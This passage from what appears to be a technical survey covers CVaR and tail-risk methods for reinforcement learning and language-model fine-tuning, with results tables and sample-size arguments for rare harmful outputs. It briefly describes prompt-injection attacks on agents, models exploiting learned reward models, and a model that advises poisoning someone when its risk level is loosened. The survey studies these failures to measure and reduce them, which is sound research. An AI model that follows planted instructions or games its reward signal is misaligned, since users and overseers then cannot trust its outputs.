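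Many environments have no settings to adjust. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, changed the policy instead. They start from the observation that a careful agent often needs to behave differently from an ordinary one in only a few states. A driver on an empty road, for example, can simply drive. Their policy is

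$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi^n$ maximises average return, $\pi'$ is adjustable and the weight $w(s)$ depends on the state. The CVaR gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains $\pi^n$ on all the stored runs, including those that the CVaR gradient discards. Since $\pi^n$ soon finds some reward, the worst returns stop being identical.

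In a version of the maze with $\pi^n$ supplied in advance, the trained weight was high only around the starting point, where the two routes split. The method also worked on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned reward for moving away from the origin in either direction, but with very noisy reward on one side. The mixture learned to move away from the noisy side, while robots trained with the plain CVaR gradient stayed near the origin.

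The mixture approach depends on the careful and ordinary policies agreeing in most states. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a simulated lunar lander that got 70 extra points, plus a large random amount, for landing on the right. In this task the ordinary policy lands on the right and the careful policy lands on the left, and the mixture became the ordinary policy.

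### Using every run

Mead and colleagues keep all the runs but cap their returns. If the cap is $\eta$, a run counts as $\min(R,\eta)$, and the policy maximises the average of that. They prove that when $\eta$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the capped average also has the best CVaR. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains why, because

$$\min(R,\eta)=\eta-(\eta-R)_+,$$

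so for a fixed $\eta$ both objectives rank policies in the same order.

At the same threshold, capped returns and the CVaR gradient give the same update on average, because their weights for a run differ only by a constant. Capping still has two practical advantages. First, standard algorithms compare each run with a typical result, so a run that reaches the cap counts as a success and its actions become more likely. Second, the cap need not follow the current policy's quantile into a flat region. Mead and colleagues move the cap a fraction of the way towards that quantile after each update, but never let it fall below a minimum set slightly above the return of an agent that does nothing useful. In their maze, such an agent scores −161 and the minimum was −151, so any run that did better than this agent still scored higher after capping.

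Each method was trained six times on the maze with α = 0.05. Return capping found the long route all six times. A version of the CVaR gradient built on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found it twice, and the plain version never reached the target. The results for return capping depended heavily on the minimum cap. When it was set to the value that the theorem recommends, the agent settled on the short route. With a low cap, all routes that reached the target scored about equally well early in training, so the agent was free to try the long one. For the lunar lander, finding a suitable minimum required training an ordinary policy first, which took 400,000 extra steps.

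Mead and colleagues also distribute the capped return over the run, so each step's reward is the amount by which it raises $\min(\text{total so far},\eta)$. Without discounting, this matches the per-step reward in Muni and colleagues' reward redistribution, described earlier. Muni and colleagues add a proof that learning with such rewards works. They study discounted runs that never end, where a penalty due at the end never arrives and the only bounded solution to Bäuerle and Ott's equation is zero for every state and budget. With redistributed rewards, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, starting from any bounded guess.

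The budget also changes by simple arithmetic, so after observing one step, the algorithm can update its estimates for every budget on its grid. The grid introduces a possible error proportional to its spacing divided by α, so going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.001 needs a grid 100 times finer to keep the same guarantee. Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid of squares where a robot loses 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 budget values and values of α from 0.01 to 1, the robot took longer and safer routes as α fell. They have not yet tried the method with neural networks.

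*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) gives another way to learn from every run, which is to train on a weighted sum of the CVaR gradient and a gradient for the average VaR. The weights do not change the goal, because CVaR at level α equals the average of VaR over all levels between 0 and α. The method adds the VaR term because VaR, unlike CVaR, has a correct step-by-step equation in terms of the current risk level. A neural network predicts the quantiles of the future return from each state, and it can learn these from every step of every run. During a run, the algorithm compares the reward so far with these predictions to work out which quantile the run is heading for, then favours actions that raise that quantile.

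Luo and Delage used only 20 runs per update. In their maze, with α = 0.1, that leaves two runs in the tail, one of which sets the threshold. The plain CVaR gradient learned nothing useful there. Return capping reached high returns but did not choose the safe route in all ten repetitions, whereas the quantile method quickly did. On the lunar lander, the quantile method was the only one that landed on the safe side almost every time. Nobody has proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. Luo and Delage point out that a developer can reduce the weight on these updates to zero late in training, which leaves the plain CVaR gradient and its guarantees.

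Most of the evidence for each method comes from its own authors. Return capping did less well in tests by Luo and Delage, who ran it on a simpler policy gradient instead of PPO and note that this may change the results. All the tests of these methods ran in simulators and used an α of 0.01 or higher. They show fairly consistently that the plain CVaR gradient is a poor choice when early runs mostly fail in the same way. Luo and Delage search only among policies without memory, so even perfect training could miss the best policy for a total that builds up over a run.

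### Learning the threshold with the policy

Another option is to train the threshold $\eta$ as a parameter alongside the policy. After each batch, the algorithm takes a small step down the slope of the Rockafellar–Uryasev function, which raises $\eta$ if more than a fraction α of the runs have a cost above $\eta$ and lowers it otherwise. With α = 0.01 and 50 runs per batch, a single batch is too small to give a usable estimate of the worst 1%, but the updates to $\eta$ combine information from many batches.

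Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this to enforce a limit $d$ on CVaR. (The paper is separate from the one by Chow and Tamar on tracking the risk level.) With a reward $R$ to maximise, their method works on

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]-d\Big),$$

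where $\lambda\ge 0$ is a price on tail harm, like the multiplier in Safe RLHF. After each batch, the algorithm updates three things:

- It moves the threshold $\eta$ as described above.
- It improves the policy by ordinary policy gradient, scoring each run as $R-\lambda(C-\eta)_+/\alpha$.
- It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $d$ and lowers it otherwise.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that $\eta$ adapts fastest and $\lambda$ slowest. The proof can therefore treat $\eta$ as settled when analysing the policy, and both as settled when analysing $\lambda$. Chow and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit, runs have a bounded length and the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. Because gradients based on whole runs are noisy when runs are long, a second version adds the remaining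 budget to the state and updates after every step.

Here a flat tail can switch off the penalty, although training continues because every run still contributes through its reward. If harm is yes-or-no and 30% of runs are harmful, then at α = 0.05 the threshold $\eta$ settles at about 1, and $(C-\eta)_+$ is almost zero for every run, so raising $\lambda$ has little effect. A developer can avoid this by fixing $\eta$ at 0, which penalises each harmful run by $20\lambda$. This is safe because a poor choice of $\eta$ can only overestimate CVaR.

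### When a penalty gives the right answer

Chow and colleagues state that a CVaR-constrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy that depends on the state, the time and the cost so far. The earlier example with actions a and b is a counterexample. When the CVaR at α = 0.05 must be at least 2, the best policy chooses b at random 30% of the time and has a mean of 6.2. The statement is true of the penalised problem, where $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are fixed.

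As shown earlier, no fixed penalty weight leads to that mixture, and the same example gives the size of the error. Suppose the policy and threshold are both chosen to maximise the score for a given weight $\lambda$. Always playing a then scores $5+3\lambda$, and always playing b scores $9-2\lambda$. The best score is lowest at $\lambda = 0.8$, where it is 7.4. If penalties were equivalent to limits, this would equal the best mean achievable within the limit, which is 6.2. The difference of 1.2 is called a duality gap.

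If we fix the threshold at 5 before choosing the multiplier $\lambda$, a policy that plays b with probability $q$ scores $5+4q+\lambda(3-10q)$. The best score is lowest at $\lambda = 0.4$, where it is exactly 6.2, so fixing the threshold first closes the gap.

Lee and colleagues use this order in their work on optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, each consisting of a best threshold plus an average. Their result for fixed thresholds, mentioned earlier, requires bounded rewards and some policy that meets the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). To extend this to the whole problem, they assume that Slater's condition also holds throughout some range of thresholds that includes the best one. The example satisfies this assumption because always playing a exceeds the limit for every threshold between 2 and about 5.15. If the policy is a neural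 network, a gap remains that is at most proportional to how badly the network approximates the policies it cannot represent.

In practice, nobody knows the right range of thresholds in advance, so the algorithm searches over all thresholds. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box to find a good policy for the current thresholds and penalty weights, then adjusts both by one small step and repeats. Lee and colleagues prove that this gets close to a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, if the black box is accurate enough and the objective is smooth. This guarantee is weaker than finding the best policy, and the method takes a lot of computation because every small step requires solving a reinforcement learning problem almost completely. It is an open question whether the gap vanishes without the extra assumption.

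The method was tested on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards, with random noise added to every action. The table gives averages over the last ten episodes for the method and for PPO with no limit.

| Task | Violations, PPO | Violations, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
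| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The limit removed violations that were very common, but in the Button task it also removed about nine tenths of the reward. Ten episodes give little evidence about rare failures, because a robot that broke a rule in one episode out of ten would still complete ten episodes without a violation about a third of the time. The limit also applies to individual steps, so it ignores how harm accumulates within an episode, a weakness described earlier.

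### How many runs learning requires

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, which adds up, over $K$ episodes, the difference between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use. The sharpest results cover processes with $S$ states and $A$ actions, small enough to list in a table, where total returns lie between 0 and 1 and only the transition probabilities are unknown. Bastani and colleagues gave regret bounds for a broad class of risk measures on whole runs in 2022. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, then proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can have a regret that grows more slowly than

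$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}.$$

Their algorithm matched this, up to logarithmic factors, when returns vary continuously. For other returns, they proved only a bound of $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$. Chen (2026) showed in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* that the same algorithm achieves the better rate for all returns, including those with ties.

Dividing by $K$ gives the average error per episode. To bring this error down to $\varepsilon$, an algorithm needs about $SA/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ episodes under the better bound and $SA/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ under the older one. Moving from the ordinary average to $\alpha = 0.001$ therefore multiplies the number of episodes by a thousand under the better bound, instead of by a million under the older one.

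Chen's improvement relies on the variance of the shortfall being at most about α, apart from estimation error. The algorithm picks the threshold that maximises its estimate of $\eta-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-R)_+]/\alpha$. This expression is zero at $\eta=0$, so its maximum is at least zero, and the estimated average shortfall is therefore at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never larger than its mean, which gives the bound on the variance. Ties don't affect this bound, because a run exactly at the threshold has no shortfall.

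Flat tails are a weakness of the policy gradient, but the CVaR objective can still be learned. The algorithm that Chen analyses includes the remaining budget in its state and estimates the value of rarely tried actions optimistically, so it keeps exploring where the gradient would be zero.

The better rate applies only after many episodes. Chen's bound has further terms that grow as $1/\alpha$, and the leading term exceeds them once the number of episodes $K$ is larger than both $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$ and $S^3AH^2/\alpha$, roughly, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Even with ten states, two actions and five steps, the first condition requires about 250 billion episodes at $\alpha = 0.001$. For a language model, whose states are all possible texts, these formulas give no usable estimate of the number of episodes needed.

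## Fine-tuning experiments with tail-risk objectives

Developers need experiments to find out whether tail-risk training works on a language model, because regret bounds cannot settle the question. Researchers have published several such experiments since 2024. Most use small models, and the tails they train on are wide, usually a tenth of all responses or more.

### Training on the worst part of each batch

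Chaudhary and colleagues made a small change to ordinary RLHF, which they call risk-averse RLHF. The model writes one response to each prompt in a batch, and a fixed classifier scores the responses. The usual PPO update then uses only the lowest-scoring ones.

Training starts with full batches and steadily drops more responses until only the worst fraction α is left, a form of the gradual tightening described earlier. The model has already been fine-tuned on positive or harmless text, so the early batches contain some successes. In the runs that compared values of α, the batch kept shrinking until 95% of the way through training. A run at α = 0.2 therefore didn't train on the worst fifth of responses alone until the last 5% of its updates.

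The update also differs from the CVaR gradient. Suppose the threshold is −2 and two responses in the tail score −3 and −5. The CVaR gradient makes both less likely. PPO compares each response's score with a prediction from a second network, the critic, which here learns only from the selected responses. If the critic predicts −4, the response that scored −3 did better than predicted, so PPO makes it more likely. This helps if every response to the prompt would fall in the tail, because −3 is better than −5, but it can reinforce a bad response when the model could also have written a good one.

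In all three tasks, the model continues a text. In the first, the prompt is up to 64 tokens of an IMDB film review, and the model adds up to 48 more, which should be positive. The second task uses comments from the Jigsaw data set and the third uses text from the RealToxicityPrompts data set. In both, the continuation should not be toxic. The table gives average scores on the most difficult prompts for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Higher is better, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three training runs.

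| Task | GPT-2 before training | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment | −2.61 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw, lack of toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts, lack of toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The sentiment gain is the largest but also the least certain. With three runs each, the difference of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. The two toxicity gains are smaller but at least five times their standard errors.

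Chaudhary and colleagues also trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on the film reviews. With their method, it scored −1.11 on the difficult prompts, compared with −1.51 with ordinary RLHF. This was a single run, and a 24-hour limit on computing time stopped it after 70% of the training data. To save memory, they used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy, so the KL penalty pulled GPT-J towards a much smaller model.

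These gains came with slightly worse language. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. The variety of words hardly changed, and the models did not just repeat "great", but some of the text made little sense. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which the sentiment classifier scored well even though the review contradicted itself.

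Risk-averse RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts. The tail objective cannot explain this, because no policy can have a higher average reward than the one that maximises it. Either ordinary RLHF had not finished improving, or the risk-averse model had moved further from the reference policy. The second explanation is plausible because the method adjusts the strength of the KL penalty using only the selected responses. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 also raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Comparing models at the same KL divergence would help separate the two explanations.

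### Difficult prompts and rare outputs

The tail in these results is a set of prompts that Chaudhary and colleagues selected before the model had written anything. They scored the text of each test prompt, kept the worst ones (for film reviews, those with a sentiment of −2.5 or lower), and averaged the scores of the model's responses to them.

This measures average behaviour on difficult prompts, which matters if hostile or toxic input is the main concern. But a disastrous response that occurs once in a thousand tries barely changes that average, and the average excludes rare disasters on ordinary prompts.

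During training, the method selects responses by their scores. Liu and colleagues describe its objective as CVaR for each prompt separately, but the method uses one response per prompt and ranks the whole batch together, which is closer to CVaR pooled across prompts. Because some prompts are much more negative than others, responses to difficult prompts probably fill most of the tail. The method may therefore work mainly by training more on difficult prompts. Running ordinary RLHF on only those prompts would test this, but it is not among the paper's six baselines.

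### One model for many risk levels

Liu and colleagues measured the tail of the outputs themselves. Their method, risk-conditioned fine-tuning, produces the model mentioned earlier that takes α as an input. It maximises per-prompt CVaR, averaged over risk levels as well as prompts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big],$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ from the prompt and α, and training adjusts it together with the policy. Each response then gets its score from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for rewards:

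$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-G)_+.$$

The KL penalty adds a further term because $G$ itself depends on the policy. This term averages to zero in ordinary RLHF but not when only the tail counts, so the method subtracts $\beta/\alpha$ from the score of every response in the tail.

Each update used eight prompts with 32 responses each, so a tail at α = 0.1 contained about three responses per prompt. That is too few to estimate the threshold well by sorting.

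Liu and colleagues tried three ways of giving the model its risk level, α. Writing α into the prompt worked worse than adjusting the output layer or the attention layers, and they chose the attention layers. Another small network turns α into weights for five sets of adjustments to those layers. This added 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

Most of the experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used levels in between. For each test prompt, the model wrote 64 responses, and CVaR at α = 0.2 was the average of the 13 lowest scores. One task used prompts from Safe-RLHF data, and the score was the output of a cost model for harm, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. On IMDB, the score was the probability of positive sentiment.

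| Model | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | IMDB, α = 0.2 | IMDB, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Told its risk level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
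| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The Safe-RLHF column at α = 0.2 is the clearest evidence that training on a tail improves the tail of a model's outputs. Training at α = 0.1 instead of α = 0.9 raised the average of the worst fifth of outputs by almost 3 points, while repeated runs differed by about 0.2 points. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the plain average, so the α = 0.9 model is the closest substitute.

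The more cautious model, trained at α = 0.1, did worse at the broad level of α = 0.8 only on IMDB, where it scored 0.79 against 0.89 for the model trained at α = 0.9. With five runs and standard deviations of about 0.25, that gap could easily be chance. On Safe-RLHF and RealToxicityPrompts, the more cautious model did slightly better at α = 0.8. This is odd, because the other model was trained on nearly the same objective as the test. As with Chaudhary and colleagues' averages, the reason may be that some runs optimised their objective better than others.

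The Safe-RLHF scores also leave out helpfulness, since both the reward and the test measure only harm. A model could therefore score well by refusing every request. The KL penalty discourages this, but the scores do not show whether the answers are still useful. The near absence of a trade-off on this task does not mean that a model can become more cautious without becoming less helpful.

The α given to the model controls its behaviour. When Liu and colleagues varied α but always measured the worst fifth of responses, the Safe-RLHF score was 8.55 at α = 0.16, 7.85 at 0.26 and 6.12 at 0.46. In one example, a user asked how to poison their boss. At α = 0.2, the model refused and suggested talking to the boss. At α = 0.8, it first called the idea illegal, then advised doing it under the supervision of a licensed professional.

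### Levels between the trained ones

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error at levels the model never trained on. If the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible CVaR at every trained level, then at any level in between it is within

$$\varepsilon+2Lh,$$

where $h$ is the largest gap between trained levels and $L$ limits how fast CVaR can change with α. The bound on $L$ contains a term proportional to $1/\alpha_{\min}$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the lowest trained level. Extending the range from 0.1 down to 0.001 makes that term 100 times larger, so the trained levels would have to be much closer together to keep the same guarantee. The guarantee also depends on $\varepsilon$ being small, and the convergence proof shows only that training approaches a stationary point.

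A simpler approach is to train separate models at two risk levels and average their logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into token probabilities. On Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, this scored 7.20, well below the risk-conditioned model's 8.54. Liu and colleagues explain that averaging logits cannot make a response likely if it is unlikely under both models. Suppose a cautious model almost always refuses, a bold one almost always gives a harmful answer, and each has a 1% chance of giving a balanced answer. Averaging their logits equally raises that chance to only about 5%, even if the balanced answer is the best one at the level in between.

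### Larger models and human judgement

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on Pythia-2.8B, which is about 40 times the size of Pythia-70M, and the Safe-RLHF test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report the same pattern, but the numbers are hard to accept as independent evidence. On Safe-RLHF, every score for Pythia-2.8B before training, with prompting, or after training at a fixed level is exactly 0.05 higher than the matching score for Pythia-70M. The difference is always 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. These constant gaps cover 84 scores. For Llama, the differences from Pythia-70M all lie between 0.11 and 0.13. Separate runs on different models would hardly ever produce such regular differences, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method works at larger scales.

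All the main scores come from learned reward or cost models, which a policy can learn to exploit. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, it preferred the model trained specifically for that level to the risk-conditioned one 56% of the time, and it never preferred the untrained model. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and suggest having people score many responses to each prompt, then averaging the lowest scores.

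### Nested risk at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, apply a nested risk measure at each token. They chose nested measures partly because static ones generally lead to policies that depend on the past. This objection is weaker for a language model because its state already contains all the text so far.

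Zhang and colleagues start with the constrained problem of maximising reward while keeping the nested risk of the cost below a limit. They then train in two stages instead of searching for the right penalty. The first stage makes the model more helpful, and the second makes it safer. Both use a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They fix the strength of the safety stage in advance because estimates of harm from sampled text are noisy and would make an adjustable penalty unstable.

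Let $\pi_r$ be the helpful model from the first stage, $y^+$ the safer response in a pair and $y^-$ the less safe one. The loss in the second stage is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_r(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_r(y^-\mid x)}-\kappa\beta\big[D(y^-)-D(y^+)\big]\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the risk term and

$$D(y)=\sum_t\Phi_{z\sim\pi_r}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

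Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $z$ is a possible next token, and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. The first two terms are ordinary DPO, which makes the safer response more likely relative to the less safe one. Training treats $D(y^+)$ as a constant, so the last term discourages the model from moving away from $\pi_r$ along the less safe response.

If $\Phi$ were an ordinary average, $D$ would be the sum of the KL divergences at each token in the response. With CVaR, $D$ depends on the tokens at one extreme, where the ratio of the two models' probabilities has changed most. The tail in the loss is therefore a tail of changes in the model. Harm enters the loss only through labels marking which response is safer, not how much safer it is. The method may well produce a safer model, but this loss gives no extra weight to a response because its harm is severe.

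Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with the three published Safe RLHF models and with SACPO, which uses the same two stages without a risk measure. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, graded the responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. Their method gave a better combination of helpfulness and safety than either alternative, and its safety scores varied less. But 83 prompts are too few to measure rare failures well. With one response to each prompt, a model that fails 1% of the time would show no failures in 43% of such tests.

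### Recognising unsafe behaviour by agents

The same paper also uses R-Judge, a collection of 569 recorded agent interactions covering 27 kinds of risk, in which a model has to say whether each interaction is safe. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CVaR and with the entropic risk measure, which weights outcomes exponentially. They report F1 scores for interactions with injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

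| Model | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| Nested entropic risk | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| Nested CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe cases. On such a set, a model that flagged every case would have an F1 of 65.1%, higher than SACPO's and only slightly lower than those of the two new models. Overall accuracy is more informative, and works out at 51% before training, 52% for SACPO, 60% for the entropic version and 64% for CVaR. SACPO uses the same training procedure as the two new models and nearly all the same settings, so most of their improvement over it probably comes from the risk term.

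This is a real gain in recognising unsafe behaviour. However, a model that is good at spotting dangerous actions in a record may still take them when it acts as an agent, and R-Judge does not measure how often that happens.

An earlier paper by much the same group, *Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds nested risk to DPO with a single kind of preference, mainly to limit drift from the reference model. The method had a smaller effect on this test, and its CVaR version reached an F1 of 60.3%.

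### Limits on quantiles

A developer can also set targets for particular quantiles of the reward distribution. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Quantile-Guided Alignment. The developer specifies how much a chosen quantile should improve, for one reward or several, and the method enforces this by changing the reward. In tests on conversation and code generation, it improved the chosen tails while maintaining overall performance.

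Changing the reward can be enough, as a constraint on the 5% quantile shows. Requiring this quantile to be at least $z$ means, apart from ties, that at most 5% of responses may score below $z$. This limits the average of a yes-or-no quantity (whether a response scores below $z$), so a developer can try to meet the limit by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every response below $z$.

As with value at risk, the worst responses could get worse without breaking the limit. Setting targets at several quantiles reduces this problem but leaves some outcomes beyond the last target. The advantage is that the user can state the requirement directly, for instance that at most one response in a hundred may contain insecure code.

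The distribution can also come from the reward model. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model to predict a distribution of possible scores for a response instead of a single number. Risk-aware training with these predictions produced fewer extremely negative responses. This approach addresses uncertainty about how good a given response is, which is a different risk from the language model sometimes writing a bad one.

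### Group-relative training

Much recent reinforcement learning for language models uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of the group, so it needs no critic. CVaR for each prompt fits this set-up because each group already contains several responses to rank.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) extends GRPO to objectives that are not simple averages over responses. It shows that CPPO, a CVaR algorithm that Ying and colleagues published in 2022, is a special case. This gives developers a general way to derive a CVaR update for GRPO, but it does not show how well such training would reduce rare harm.

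A risk objective can also encourage risk-seeking. The same paper discusses an entropic objective from Jiang and colleagues (2025) that does this when its parameter is positive, giving extra weight to the best responses. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses quantiles for a different purpose. It replaces the group's average score with a quantile as the baseline for comparison, which made training on mathematical reasoning more stable. A baseline that is the same for all responses to a prompt leaves the expected update essentially unchanged, so the objective is still a higher average reward.

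### How the objectives compare

| Study | What the tail consists of | Role in training | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Lowest-scoring responses in a batch of different prompts | Objective | 0.2 to 0.4 in the comparison of levels |
| Liu and colleagues | Lowest-scoring responses to each prompt | Objective | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, two-stage method | Largest changes in token probabilities | Extra term in the loss, with a fixed weight | Applies to each token |
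| Quantile-Guided Alignment | Chosen quantiles of one or more rewards | Constraint | The user chooses |

Because these methods optimise different quantities, their scores cannot be used to rank them. Only Liu and colleagues directly compare two CVaR methods. When they trained their own algorithm separately at each level, it did better than risk-averse RLHF in most cases, and they suggest that selecting the tail by a hard cut-off is less effective. Their comparison measured CVaR for each prompt, which their algorithm optimises and risk-averse RLHF does not.

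The studies also leave the case for randomisation largely untested. Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues make CVaR the whole objective, with no separate limit on harm. Zhang and colleagues start from such a limit but train with a fixed weight. None of these experiments would reveal a policy that must choose at random to stay within a CVaR limit, like the one that played b 30% of the time. They also would not reveal the need for a record of past harm, because all the training used single responses instead of agent episodes.

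The width of the tail matters most for deployment. Both CVaR studies set α far above the rate at which current agents seriously fail. Suppose a model gives a response that scores 20 points below the rest of its tail once in a thousand tries. Eliminating that response would raise CVaR at α = 0.2 by only 0.1, which is less than the variation between training runs in Liu and colleagues' Safe-RLHF test. Their experiments therefore might not detect the removal or appearance of such a failure.

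An obvious reason for choosing wide tails is that narrow ones require more samples. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), training with a CVaR limit at level α effectively uses only $\alpha N$ of $N$ samples. Liu and colleagues had about three tail responses per prompt at α = 0.1. To have as many at α = 0.001, they would have needed 3,200 responses to every prompt at every update, or a way to find bad responses without relying on random sampling.

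## Failures too rare to appear in training samples

If a model fails once in a million responses, only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 responses will contain a failure. In the other 999, every response is acceptable, so a CVaR objective trains on the worst of these acceptable responses. Lowering α does not help, because these batches contain no failures.

A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. At a failure rate of $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses are all safe is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so $n$ safe responses show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 safe responses, the model could still fail as often as once in 3,300 responses. Measuring the rate takes many more samples. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within about 10%, an evaluator needs around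 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safety training). They first had each model answer each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table compares the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in each test.

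| Model | Single answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags safe answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000 safe ones.

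### Importance sampling

Importance sampling measures a rare event by drawing samples from a second distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common. Each sample then gets a weight that corrects for the change. Let $\pi$ be the model, $q$ the proposal, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if response $y$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of harm is

$$p=\sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\Big].$$

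Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million under the model and one half under the proposal. Each failure in the sample then counts as two millionths of a failure. A sample of 1,000 responses contains about 500 failures, and the estimate is right to within about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need a billion responses to be as accurate.

The ideal proposal produces only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because that would require already knowing which responses are harmful.

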